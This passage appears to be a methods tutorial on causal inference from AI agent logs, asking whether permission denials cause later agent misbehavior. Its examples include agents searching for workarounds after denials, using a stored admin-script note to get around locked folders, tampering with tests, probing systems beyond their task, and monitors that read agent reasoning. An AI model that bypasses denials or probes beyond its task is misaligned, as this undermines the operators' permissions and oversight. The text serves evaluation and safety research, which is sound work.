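$$\prod_k\frac{q_{\text{new}}(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)}{q_{\text{old}}(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)}$$

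The first product is used to estimate how another agent would have behaved in this environment, and the second to estimate how this agent would have behaved if it had met different states. The probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens, or pieces of text, it writes belong only in the first product.

The weight for a denial depends only on how likely the system was to deny the request once the agent had made it. A system can deny only what the agent requests, but the request also stays in the context and can affect later behavior directly. The analyst therefore has to treat the request as part of the recorded history, and its probability doesn't enter the weight.

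Token probabilities do help answer questions about the policy, such as whether an earlier version of a model would have broken fewer rules on the same work. They can also provide exposure probabilities when another language model produces the risky state. For example, if one agent sends another a misleading instruction, the sender's token probabilities indicate how likely that message was.

Even then, the result depends on how the analyst applies the weights. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a paper on training agents, explains that weights for individual tokens correct the actions at each stored history but leave the histories as the old agent produced them. The estimate therefore combines the new agent's tendency with the old agent's state exposure. If the new agent rarely causes refusals, the estimate would not reflect that. Weights for the whole session correct both the actions and the histories,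 but they vary enormously.

The probability of the recorded text is also only a proxy for the probability of the action. An agent can delete a file with several different commands and reach each command through many lines of reasoning, so the probability of deleting the file is the sum over every such combination of reasoning and command. Often the analyst cannot get even the recorded text's probability, because companies often provide access to models without it, as *OTROPE* (2026) notes in its work on off-policy evaluation.

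Liu and colleagues tested weighting on four sets of agent tasks where the probabilities were available. They tried to rank versions of an agent that replaced none to all of its actions with random ones. The ratios for whole sessions spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The rankings from ordinary weighting had an average correlation of −0.61 with the true ones, so they tended to put the worse versions first. Dividing by the sum of the weights raised the correlation to +0.48, but when sessions were long, one of them dominated the estimate. A learned simulator of the environment, which is closer to g-computation, reached +0.82. Most of the rankings contained only five versions, so the individual correlations are rough.

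Weights for denials should usually be less extreme, because each step contributes one yes-or-no event instead of hundreds of tokens. Grouping actions into a few types gives a similar advantage in off-policy evaluation. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) did this in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, using logs from a health-coaching agent with seven users. They reduced each action to two choices, which tool to use (if any) and whether to answer briefly or in detail, and estimated the probability of each choice from the logs. A policy of always using a tool scored best on average, but it scored worse than never using one for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. They weighted each turn separately and did not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

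### What each method has to get right

G-computation and weighting share the assumptions of exchangeability, positivity and consistency. They differ in what the analyst has to model:

| Method | Models that must be correct |
|---|---|
| G-computation by simulation | The agent's next actions, the environment's responses, and violations given the history |
| Inverse-probability weighting | The exposure probability at every step, the chance of an early end, and the marginal structural model |

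Whether exposure or the agent's behavior is easier to model depends on the risky state. If denials come from a server that fails more often under heavy load, a few variables may predict them well, while the agent's next twenty actions are very hard to predict, so weighting is attractive. If the risky state is an angry user, its probability depends on the whole conversation, and the exposure model is also hard to build. If a fixed rule decides every request, the exposure probability is always 0 or 1, so there are no comparable sessions to weight.

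Doubly robust estimators use both kinds of model and need only one kind to be right. For the regime with two denials, one such estimator averages the following quantity over all sessions:

$$b_0+\frac{R_0}{p_0}\,(b_1-b_0)+\frac{R_0R_1}{p_0\,p_1}\,(Y-b_1)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the exposure probabilities for the early and later denials. The term $b_1$ is the predicted chance of a violation with both denials, given whether the agent searched, and $b_0$ is the same prediction before we know about the search. The average of $b_0$ is what g-computation gives when it works backward from the outcome. The other two terms use weights to correct errors in the predictions. In the example log, we can spoil either part on purpose by ignoring the search:

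| Predictions $b_0$ and $b_1$ | Exposure probabilities | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the search | Correct | 10.8% |
| Correct | Ignore the search | 10.8% |
| Ignore the search | Ignore the search | 12.4% |

In the first row, both predictions are 12.4%, and the weighted correction subtracts 1.6 points. In the second row, the predictions are right on average, so the faulty weights have no errors to magnify. In the third row, the estimate is the same as the direct comparison.

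With more steps, according to Hernán and Robins, the estimate is also right in large samples if the exposure models are correct up to some step and the outcome models are correct from the next step onward. With 40 possible denials, any of 41 combinations of correct models is enough.

Double robustness offers less protection for agent logs than it seems to, because both sets of models have to reduce the same long text to a manageable list of features. If the list leaves out something important, such as a warning in an error message, both are likely to be wrong together, as in the third row. Double robustness also doesn't help with causes missing from the log, histories that always or never lead to a denial, or misbehavior scored incorrectly. It doesn't prevent unstable weights either. In the ranking experiment by Liu and colleagues, the doubly robust estimates had an average correlation of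 −0.15.

The formula above can also produce a probability below 0 or above 1. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation avoids this by building the weights into the backward regressions. *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) combines this method with marginal structural models and with weights for patients who leave a study.

### An order of work

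An analyst with a log and a question about denials could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the target trial, including the regimes to compare, the starting point and the outcome. Do this before looking at violation rates.
2. Make a table with one row for each request that the system could have denied. Each row should contain only what the log recorded before the system replied, including the request itself.
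3. Fit a model for the chance of a denial given everything in the row, and another given only the earlier denials. Fit a corresponding pair for the chance that the session continues. Let the step number have a smooth effect, since few sessions will have a denial at any particular step.
4. Multiply the probabilities to get the weights, and check that the stabilized ones average about 1 at every step. Hernán and Robins treat a departure from 1 as a sign of a faulty model or of histories that almost never lead to one of the two states.
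5. Check that the weights have removed the confounding. In the weighted example log, the later denial follows an early one in 60% of sessions whether or not the agent searched. The average alone cannot show this: if the exposure model ignored the search, every stabilized weight would be exactly 1, and the estimate would still be confounded. If the check fails, improve the model, or choose its coefficients to achieve balance directly, an approach that *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (2026) reviews.
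6. Calculate the effective sample size, $(\sum_i W_i)^2/\sum_i W_i^2$, for each regime. In the example log, the 24,000 sessions with two denials are worth 19,200 equally weighted ones. Jayanetti and Kalia (2026), in *Marginal Structural Models for Electricity Demand under Treatment-Confounder Feedback*, found that this number fell sharply when they multiplied weights over three days instead of using one. Their estimates of the effect of temperature also fell, from about 10 to between 5.2 and 8.1, and they judged the three-day figures compromised.
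7. Read the sessions with the largest weights, since a few of them may determine the result. Many analysts cap extreme weights, and *DeepBlip* (2025) describes the 1st and 99th percentiles as the usual limits. Capping makes the estimate more stable but lets some confounding back in, so report the result with and without it.
8. Fit the marginal structural model, with robust standard errors or a bootstrap over whole sessions.
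9. Estimate the same regimes by g-computation, and bootstrap the difference between the two answers. If it is larger than chance would explain, re-examine all the models before turning to a doubly robust estimate.

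## Causes of misbehavior that the log does not record

G-computation and weighting both rely on exchangeability, the assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both entry into the risky state and later misbehavior, given the recorded history. Medical researchers can rarely be confident of this. For example, an undiagnosed illness may make a patient look unwell, which leads a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the same illness may affect the patient's recovery. A language model responds only to its input, which a log can store. This suggests that exchangeability should be easier to satisfy for agents than for patients.

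### The full-context argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The probabilities of an agent's next action depend only on the model, its settings and its context. The rest is a random draw by the software that samples the output.
2. A log can record the model, the settings and the context.
3. An unrecorded factor can therefore affect the next action only by changing something recorded.
4. So among sessions with the same model, settings and context up to a request, nothing unrecorded confounds the effect of a refusal on the next action.

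The conclusion holds even if unrecorded factors affect the refusal. For example, a permission server might refuse more requests when it is busy, while the log omits how busy it was. The server's load affects whether the agent's request is refused, but it affects the model only through the text the server returns. Load is therefore not a confounder, because a confounder would also have to affect the outcome by another route. Similarly, a model that suspects it is in a test formed that suspicion from its context.

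*Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper on when to intervene in an agent's work, defines an agent policy as a function from the interaction history to a reasoning trace and a tool call. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* makes three assumptions: the recorded history determines the context, the sampling noise is independent of everything else, and the environment's responses are reproducible. It proves that the agent's action at any step is then as good as random given the history, even if an unrecorded difference in task difficulty affects the whole session. According to the paper, epidemiologists have to argue for this condition, but here it follows from how the agent works. The main remaining concern in the paper is positivity, the requirement that every action under comparison has some chance of being taken after a given history, because a model may nearly always act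 the same way.

That proof is about the effects of the agent's own actions, whose randomness comes from the sampler and is unrelated to task difficulty. A refusal, however, comes from the environment and may well be related to task difficulty. For risky states, the argument therefore depends on knowing everything that affects the outcome, which is realistic only when the outcome is the next action.

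### What logs leave out

The second premise is that a log can record the full context, but many logs don't. Missing information causes confounding only if it is linked to both the risky state and the next action.

Hidden reasoning is the most obvious gap in the log, and it can affect what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave small language models pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a file was locked. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 18 of 114 pairs when this was allowed and in 4 when it broke the rule. When the model used its own reasoning, the lock had a stronger effect on its action. In a second set of prompts, the lock changed partway through. Without reasoning, the model tended to act on the outdated status, moving the file that was now locked in 17 pairs and the one that was now unlocked in 4.

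Hidden reasoning usually doesn't confound the effect of a refusal. An ordinary permission system receives the request but not the reasoning behind it, so among sessions with identical histories and requests, the reasoning can't affect whether the system refuses. But if a monitor reads the reasoning and blocks requests that look suspicious, refusals would be most common in sessions where the agent was already planning something bad. An analyst who couldn't read the plans would then blame the refusals for the misbehavior that followed.

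A log may also keep the original messages but not the condensed version that replaced them, in which case an analyst doesn't know what the model read. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* treats the missing information as an unmeasured confounder that no reweighting of the log can remove. None of its own sessions triggered condensation, so it couldn't measure how much the omission matters. It suggests randomizing whether the context is condensed at a fixed point, which is possible because the harness controls this step. For studies of the next action, saving the condensed text would be enough.

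Memory stores carry notes from one session to the next. *MMLA* (2026) describes a learning system with memory that saves an item only when an unrecorded verifier is confident about it. Cases with saved items turn out better later, but this may reflect the verifier's confidence rather than the saving. In an agent log, a note such as "this customer's folders are locked, use the admin script" would tend to be written where refusals are common, and it also gives the agent a way around them. If the log omits the note, refusals will seem to cause the workaround even if the note prompted it.

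Unlogged system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) can have the same effect. A security-conscious company might lock more folders and also tell its agents to finish their work without disturbing staff. Its agents would meet more refusals and be less likely to ask for help, even if neither caused the other.

Some services route each request to one of several models. Frauen and colleagues note that if a router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model will look worse than it is, and they consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to correct for this. Hard tasks probably also meet more refusals, so an analyst who doesn't know which model handled each step could mistake a difference between models for an effect of refusals. Users also choose between models, and Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that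 a developer's familiarity with a program may affect both which coding assistant they use and whether its repair succeeds. To address this, Jin and Syrgkanis score outputs using a small randomized experiment, rerun each model on stored contexts, and use the large log only to reduce random error.

Finally, a provider may change a model or its settings without changing the model's name. If this happens in the same week that an operator tightens permissions, the log will show both more refusals and different behavior. Comparing only sessions from the same day helps, unless the provider makes the change for some customers before others.

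The analyst often doesn't need to see the hidden item. A provider could give each response a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the model, its settings or any hidden text changes. The analyst could then compare only sessions with matching fingerprints, although exact matches will be rare when contexts are long.

### Outcomes many steps later

The full-context argument applies only to a single action. If an agent tampers with a test thirty steps after a refusal, the environment has responded thirty times in between. Those responses depend on facts that were not in the context at the time of the refusal, such as how hard the task was. The same facts may have helped cause the refusal.

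In the earlier example of 1,000 invented sessions, 8.4% of sessions with a refusal contained misbehavior, against 3.6% of the others, only because hard tasks led to both refusals and misbehavior. Suppose the log doesn't show which tasks are hard, and the context is identical in every session up to the first request. If a hard and an easy session return the same text, the agent's next action still has the same probabilities in both. But hard tasks later produce more failed attempts, which lead to misbehavior. The gap of 4.8 percentage points therefore reappears, and adjusting for what the log recorded before the refusal can't remove it.

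Later text would reveal the difficulty, but the refusal may have affected that text. Comparing sessions with similar later text can therefore introduce the same bias as holding the search for workarounds fixed. G-computation doesn't solve the problem either. To simulate sessions without refusals, it would learn how the environment behaves from the recorded sessions without refusals, and 80% of those are easy, compared with half of all sessions. A perfect copy of the agent wouldn't help, because the error is in the model of the environment.

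A user's intent can confound the estimate in the same way. Someone trying to extract confidential data may begin with the same words as an honest colleague, then give contradictory instructions and press the agent to break a rule. If the agent breaks it, the contradictory instructions would look like the cause. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the user's hidden state has no effect on a model's output once the context and the model are fixed. They limit this assumption to single exchanges because it generally fails when the user and the model respond to each other over several turns.

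Another way to achieve exchangeability for refusals is to record everything that affects them. An operator can do this because a permission system is software, and its settings and inputs can be logged. Task difficulty then has no unrecorded way to affect a refusal, and the length of the follow-up no longer matters. But if the rules are fixed, the same settings and inputs always produce the same result, so no refused session has a comparable session without a refusal. The method also doesn't work for user anger, because nobody can record everything that makes a user angry.

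### A cohort study of 200 agents

Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed AI agents using a design modeled on the Nurses' Health Study, an epidemiological study that tracked the habits and illnesses of more than 100,000 American nurses. They treated each agent as a participant, its language model as its genes, and the number of tasks it had completed as its age.

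The first cohort had 200 agents built on nine models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order, with a command line, a tool for running code, and a notebook that kept its notes between tasks. The instructions listed the files needed for each task and described the other files in the folder as not part of the task, but gave no guidance on whether to open them. The agents completed all 3,600 task runs.

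The exposure was "curiosity", which meant opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need. The outcome was "probing", which meant looking outside the task folder, searching the system, inspecting the machine, trying something the environment blocked, or using private information the agent had found. Fixed rules scored every command from the log. Curiosity occurred in 834 tasks (23%) and probing in 641 (18%).

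Jiang and Colditz followed each task until the agent first probed or the task ended, and counted curiosity only if it came before any probing. This avoids immortal time bias. They compared agents that had been curious earlier in the current task with agents that had never been curious in any task. Agents that had been curious only in previous tasks formed a separate group, as former smokers do in studies of smoking.

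After adjustment, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high following curiosity as without it (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the association is causal, preventing curiosity would have prevented an estimated 25% of probing (5% to 38%). Curiosity fell with experience, from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19%.

A second cohort of 106 agents on the same nine models, each given 20 tasks, tested whether checking data improves accuracy. The agents examined the data before choosing an analytical rule in 76% of tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer in 30%. When an agent had checked one standard deviation more often on earlier tasks, its odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next task were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82, 0.67 to 0.98). If this relationship is causal, about 7% of the wrong or missing answers (0% to 14%) would have been avoided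 had every agent checked as often as the top quarter did. When two agents on the same model worked on the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

Both exposures are actions the agents took, so the 25% is an estimate of how much probing follows from another of the agents' behaviors, not how much the environment causes. Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open. But an agent that tries to open a locked file is refused, and the refusal may itself affect what the agent does, so locking files might prevent less probing than the estimate implies.

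### What the regression adjusts for

The regression for the first cohort adjusts for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was, measured by command number. Adjusting for the model matters a lot because some models may be more likely both to open extra files and to probe. The fixed task list also removes differences in the work assigned.

The regression doesn't adjust for what the agent writes in its notebook. If an agent writes "look around thoroughly before starting" after its third task, the note may lead it to open an unneeded file in the fourth and then search the rest of the machine. Opening the file would then predict the search without causing it.

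Earlier behavior can also affect later behavior through the notebook. An agent that opens extra files and finds them useless may write this down and stop, which could be one reason curiosity declined. An agent that finds something interesting may record where to look next. The notebook is therefore both a result of earlier curiosity and a possible cause of later curiosity and probing. This is treatment-confounder feedback, so simply adding the notebook's contents to the regression would not solve the problem.

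The comparison group makes this more important. The odds ratio compares "currently curious" agents with agents that had never been curious. Many of the currently curious agents had probably been curious before, since the 110 agents that were ever curious were curious in an average of 7.6 tasks each. The odds ratio thus combines the effect of opening a file in the current task with the effects of a longer history of curiosity and of whatever made the two groups different.

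A weighted analysis would first model curiosity by estimating, for each task, the probability that the agent opens an unneeded file, given its model, the task, the notebook at the start of the task, and its earlier curiosity and probing. The numerator of the stabilized weight would use only the model, the task and earlier curiosity. The final regression would include current and earlier curiosity, the model and the task, but not the notebook. It could then estimate how much probing to expect from agents that are never curious, always curious, or curious only in early tasks.

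Weighting would still not adjust for a plan that an agent forms within a task. Even in the first task, when the notebook is empty, an agent might decide in its reasoning to survey the whole machine, then open an extra file and go on to probe because of that plan. The agent's reasoning usually doesn't confound the effect of a refusal, but it can easily confound the effect of the agent's own behavior. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that they cannot rule out unmeasured confounding.

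### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. The E-value is a simple version. Suppose a hidden condition is $x$ times as common in sessions with a refusal as in the others, and makes misbehavior $y$ times as likely. The largest risk ratio it can produce when refusals have no effect is

$$\frac{xy}{x+y-1}$$

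The E-value is the answer when $x$ and $y$ are equal and just large enough to account for the observed risk ratio $RR$:

$$\text{E-value}=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the example with unrecorded difficulty, the risk ratio is 8.4 divided by 3.6, or 2.33, and the E-value is $2.33+\sqrt{2.33\times1.33}=4.1$. To account for the whole gap, a hidden condition would need both associations to be about 4.1, or one could be weaker if the other were stronger. Task difficulty is strong enough, because hard tasks are four times as common among sessions with a refusal and make misbehavior five times as likely, which together can produce a risk ratio of up to 2.5.

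Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, recommend taking the square root of an odds ratio before calculating its E-value if the outcome occurs in 15% or more of cases. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks, so Jiang and Colditz's odds ratio of 1.96 becomes 1.40, which gives an E-value of 2.1. The lower end of their interval, 1.08, gives an E-value of 1.2 after the same adjustment. If the odds refer to single commands, where probing is rarer, the square root is unnecessary and the E-values are 3.3 and 1.4. A fairly weak influence from the notebook could therefore extend the interval to include no effect, and a moderate one could explain the whole estimate.

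An E-value gives the minimum strength a hidden cause would need to fully explain an association, but it can't show whether a cause that strong exists. Comparing the E-value with the strength of recorded variables helps in judging whether such a cause is plausible. In a study of low income and mortality, Inoue and colleagues found that the association would survive a hidden confounder three times as strong as sex. For agents, it would be useful to compare the E-value with how much models differ in curiosity and probing.

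### Hidden causes that act at every step

The E-value treats exposure as a single event, but in a session with 40 requests, a hidden cause can act at each one. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show how quickly the bias can grow in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. They use $\Gamma$ for the largest factor by which hidden information can change the odds of an exposure at one step, given the recorded history.

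Their example translates easily to refusals. In half of all sessions, the user is determined to have a rule broken and the agent always gives in. In the other half, it never misbehaves. Refusals have no effect, but at every step their odds are 1.2 times as high in the first kind of session, which means a 52% chance of a refusal instead of 48%. With unlimited data and correct weights based on the recorded history, an analyst would estimate:

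| Steps in the session | Misbehavior if always refused | Misbehavior if never refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 40 | 97% | 3% |

The true figure is 50% in every cell. A bias that is barely noticeable in one step produces an almost complete reversal over 40 steps, and collecting more sessions doesn't reduce it. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden factors can affect every step, estimates of this kind are almost always unreliable.

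Worst-case bounds are more useful when hidden factors affect only one known step. For example, doctors treating sepsis may decide whether to give antibiotics on arrival partly because of conditions missing from the records, then follow standard procedures based on recorded measurements. In a simulation where the hidden factor changed the odds of the first decision fivefold, the bounds correctly favored antibiotics until the analyst allowed for a $\Gamma$ of 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides the weights by $\Gamma$, no longer favored antibiotics at 1.75. The approach might suit an agent system in which an administrator sets the initial permissions for unrecorded reasons and software then applies them to recorded requests. Even in these simulations, estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

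The analyst still has to choose a plausible $\Gamma$. With one refusal and a yes-or-no outcome, the bounds include no effect once $\Gamma$ reaches the observed odds ratio, which is 2.46 in the example with unrecorded difficulty. An analyst who considered a $\Gamma$ of 2 generous would conclude that refusals cause misbehavior, but difficulty actually changes the odds of a refusal from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16.

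### Negative controls

A negative control checks the analysis on a relationship where the true effect is zero. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the exposure must not affect the negative-control outcome, and that outcome must share the real outcome's sources of bias. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a study of COVID-19 vaccines in American veterans. The vaccines are thought to have no effect on infection in the first ten days, so an analysis that finds an effect in that period is biased.

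An investigator could rerun each logged session's task in a separate copy of the environment, with the permission granted and no shared memory, a control that would be hard to arrange in medicine. A refusal in the first run can't affect the second, but task difficulty affects both. In the invented example, the second runs would contain misbehavior in 8.4% of cases where the first run met a refusal and 3.6% where it didn't, which would show that the whole gap is due to confounding. Without the permission, the second run might meet the same refusal and misbehave in response. The check would not detect confounding by a live user's intent unless the same user took part again.

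A negative-control exposure has no effect on misbehavior but shares causes with the risky state. A good candidate is an error that the server recorded but never returned to the agent. By the full-context argument, such an error can't have influenced the agent if it changed nothing else in the environment. If these errors still predict misbehavior after adjustment, the analysis has probably left out something about the environment that affects both.

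Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that an association with a negative control may come from scoring errors or the selection of sessions instead of confounding. Finding no association doesn't prove that there is no confounding, because two biases may cancel, or the hidden cause may affect the control less than the real outcome. A small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main estimate, so even a very large log can't rule out confounding. Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide before the analysis how close to zero a control result must be to count as null.

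## Too few comparable sessions

Even a log that records every confounder can't show what a denial does if no comparable session went without one. G-computation and weighting therefore both need positivity. After every history that a regime can produce, the state the regime calls for must have some chance of occurring:

$$\Pr[R_k=r_k\mid \bar R_{k-1}=\bar r_{k-1},\bar L_k=\bar l_k]>0$$

Statisticians also call this condition overlap, because the histories of exposed and unexposed sessions have to overlap.

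### Impossible and rare combinations

Some combinations can't occur. If a company's permission system denies every write to the production database, the log has no session in which such a request succeeded, and collecting more sessions won't produce one. Fixed protocols cause the same problem in medicine. Feng and colleagues give the example of a rule that patients always start dialysis when their creatinine, a waste product in the blood, passes a set level. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that it is philosophically difficult even to think about the outcome under an exposure that had no chance of occurring. An operator can still sensibly ask what would happen if a write were allowed, since someone could change the permission rule, but the old log doesn't contain the answer.

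The usual methods may still produce an estimate. In the log of 100,000 sessions, the violation rate with no denials is 3.6%. Suppose we change the example so that agents that search for workarounds always meet a later denial. If the system never denied anything, a fifth of sessions would contain a search, and the log has no evidence of how those would end. Their violation rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. Weighting gives 2.0%, which is the rate in sessions without a search. G-computation gives 3.6% if its regression assumes that a later denial adds the same risk whether or not the agent searched, but that assumption is correct only because we built the example that way.

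Other combinations are possible but rare. Suppose instead that 1% of searching agents avoid a later denial. Of the 60,000 sessions without an early denial, 12,000 contain a search, and only 120 of those have no later denial. These 120 represent 20,000 sessions, so each has a weight of 167. About 12 of them will contain a violation, and each violation moves the estimate by 0.17 percentage points. The standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.55 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 4.7%. More data would help here, but restoring the original precision would require a log 16 times as large.

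Whether a gap in the log is a problem depends on the regime being evaluated. An analyst evaluating the earlier rule that denies the later request only if the agent has been searching doesn't need sessions in which a searching agent avoided a denial. The analyst can therefore estimate the rule's 4.4% violation rate from this altered log at least as precisely as from the original.

### Why the full transcript leaves nothing to compare

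By the full-context argument, adjusting for everything the model read removes confounding of its next action. Following that advice literally also removes every comparison:

1. Let $C$ be the context from which the model chooses its next action.
2. $C$ includes the system's reply, so it already shows whether a denial occurred. $\Pr[R=1\mid C]$ is therefore always 0 or 1, and sessions with the same $C$ cannot differ in exposure.
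3. We can stop just before the reply. Let $H$ be the text up to and including the request. Two sessions with the same $H$ could get different replies, and comparing their next actions would involve no confounding.
4. In a long session, $H$ may run to thousands of words, and practically no two sessions share it. We need the misbehavior rate after $H$ with a denial and without one, but we have a single session with a single reply.
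5. We therefore have to group histories by some summary $s$ of $H$, such as the type of task and the number of earlier denials. Most groups now contain sessions of both kinds.
6. The histories within a group still differ. Let $m_1(h)$ and $m_0(h)$ be the chances that the next action is misbehavior after history $h$, with and without a denial. The difference we observe within a group is then

$$\underbrace{\sum_h \big(m_1(h)-m_0(h)\big)\Pr[h\mid R=1,s]}_{\text{effect among denied sessions}}+\underbrace{\sum_h m_0(h)\big(\Pr[h\mid R=1,s]-\Pr[h\mid R=0,s]\big)}_{\text{confounding}}$$

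The confounding term is zero if the denied and undenied sessions in a group have the same mix of histories, or if $m_0(h)$ is the same for every history in the group. A good summary therefore has to keep either the parts of the history that predict a denial or the parts that predict misbehavior without one.

Suppose half of users warn the agent not to touch the settings, but the summary leaves out whether they did. The system denies 90% of requests after a warning and 30% otherwise. The agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions with a warning and 10% of sessions without one, whether or not its request is denied. Misbehavior then follows 4% of denials and 9% of successful requests, so denials appear to prevent it. Adding the warning to the summary fixes this, but it also makes denials easier to predict, as will each further detail that affects them.

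D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that overlap becomes a more restrictive assumption as the summary gains details. If every request's probability of denial, given the summary, lies between 10% and 90%, no method can use the summary to predict denials correctly more than 90% of the time. If the system also denies half of all requests and the summary has 1,024 uncorrelated features, their bound limits the average difference per feature between denied and undenied requests to 0.08 standard deviations. The limit is looser when the features are strongly correlated. A long summary of varied details can therefore satisfy overlap only if most of the details reveal almost nothing about the denial.

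Experiments with chatbots have the same difficulty. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) considers an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. This identifies the effect of the assignment, but not the effect of an uncivil message in the middle of a conversation, because the person's own replies helped bring that message about and each history may be "effectively unique". Fresh and Shin also define effects among conversations with similar summarized histories, but these again depend on how good the summary is.

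Overlap can also look worse than it is. If only the folder and the user's role affect denials, and the true probabilities of denial are moderate, a model fitted to whole transcripts may still pick up irrelevant wording that happens to separate the denied sessions from the rest, and return probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this from a real failure of positivity because the data can still identify the effect, though the weights become unstable. Fitting the model on one part of the log and testing it on another helps to tell the two apart, since accidental patterns won't predict denials in the second part.

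### A test on real chat logs

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used logs from 15 deployed language models to estimate how a model declining a request affects whether the user sends another message. It adjusted for the text of the user's first message, summarized as an embedding (1,024 numbers representing its content) and a risk score. Comparisons were possible because a model's output is partly random. For example, one prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations, and the model declined nine times and complied once.

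Kireyev analyzed 19 combinations of model and dataset, and 13 gave usably precise estimates. One of the failures was Llama-2-13b-chat, which declined 68% of risky requests. For nearly half of those requests, the estimated chance of declining was above 90%. Although the model had declined 1,608 times, the interval for the effect was 23 points wide. The estimate moved from −24.5 to −18.0 points when Kireyev dropped requests whose estimated chance of declining fell outside 10% to 90%. The models that an operator most wants to audit can therefore be the hardest to study. Kireyev also studied only the user's next message, because conversations diverge after the first reply.

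Agent logs would contain this kind of randomness where another language model produces the risky state, for instance an automated monitor that approves requests.

### Long sessions and rare misbehavior

Overlap that is adequate at each step can still leave very few sessions at the end. Suppose a session has a 90% chance at every step of staying on the regime under study. Out of 100,000 sessions:

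| Steps | Sessions still on the regime | Violations if the rate is 1% | Violations if the rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34,868 | 349 | 35 |
| 20 | 12,158 | 122 | 12 |
| 50 | 515 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Stabilized weights would all equal 1 here, but they can't replace the lost sessions. At 50 steps, five violations in 515 sessions give a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.3% for the violation rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 60% chance that the 515 sessions contain no violations. A bootstrap would then give a standard error of zero, even though the data are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%.

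Comparing many exposure patterns is harder still. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, considers a trial that randomly assigns treatment on ten occasions. Such a trial would need nearly 12,000 patients for a 99% chance of including every possible treatment pattern. By the same calculation, a trial with 20 occasions would need about 19 million.

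### What the remedies change

Capping the weights is the easiest remedy. In the altered log, where 1% of searching agents avoid a later denial, the common cap at the 99th percentile cuts the weight of each of the 120 crucial sessions from 167 to 8.3. The estimate falls from 3.6% to 2.1%, and its narrow interval of about 1.9% to 2.3% excludes the correct answer. The capped estimate describes a population in which about 1% of agents search, whereas 20% would search if the system never denied anything.

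An analyst can instead drop requests whose outcome was nearly certain. The result would then apply only to borderline requests, which may be few and may not be the ones that worry the operator. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if a model can predict denials with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of requests have an exposure probability between 10% and 90%. Because of treatment-confounder feedback, exclusions should also use only information available before the first exposure. Dropping every session with a search, for example, would repeat the earlier mistake of holding the search fixed, and give an effect of 4.0 points instead of 7.2. To exclude sessions using later information, the analyst can start a new target trial at the later request and study that denial alone.

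A shorter follow-up keeps more sessions but misses delayed effects. In the example above, 59% of sessions are still on the regime after five steps. A compromise is to follow the whole session under the regime "no denials in the first ten steps, then the usual practice". About 35,000 sessions would fit this regime, although this comparison would provide less information about late denials.

Regimes that multiply the odds of a denial change the question more explicitly. Kennedy shows that they need no positivity assumption, because they leave probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. If there is a 10% chance of a denial at each of 50 steps, halving the odds would reduce the average number of denials per session from 5 to 2.6. The effective sample size would be about 29,000, compared with 515 for "never denied". *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (Kim, Kennedy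 and Naimi, 2019) proves that this kind of advantage grows almost exponentially with the number of steps. The paper applies the method to a trial of daily aspirin that followed 1,228 women for up to 89 weeks. So few were still taking the tablets late in the study that Kim and colleagues found it hard to imagine a realistic intervention in which everyone took them throughout.

The extra precision comes from studying a change close to current practice. In the altered log, halving the odds of denial reduces the largest weight in the no-denial sessions from 167 to 2.5, but it lowers a searching agent's chance of a later denial only from 99% to 98%. The violation rate falls from 7.1% to 6.1%, while removing all denials would bring it to 3.6%. Kennedy describes such effects as "more descriptive than prescriptive" and recommends plotting them over a range of multipliers. Estimates of these effects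 also can't be doubly robust, because the exposure probabilities define the regime and a wrong exposure model therefore gives the wrong regime.

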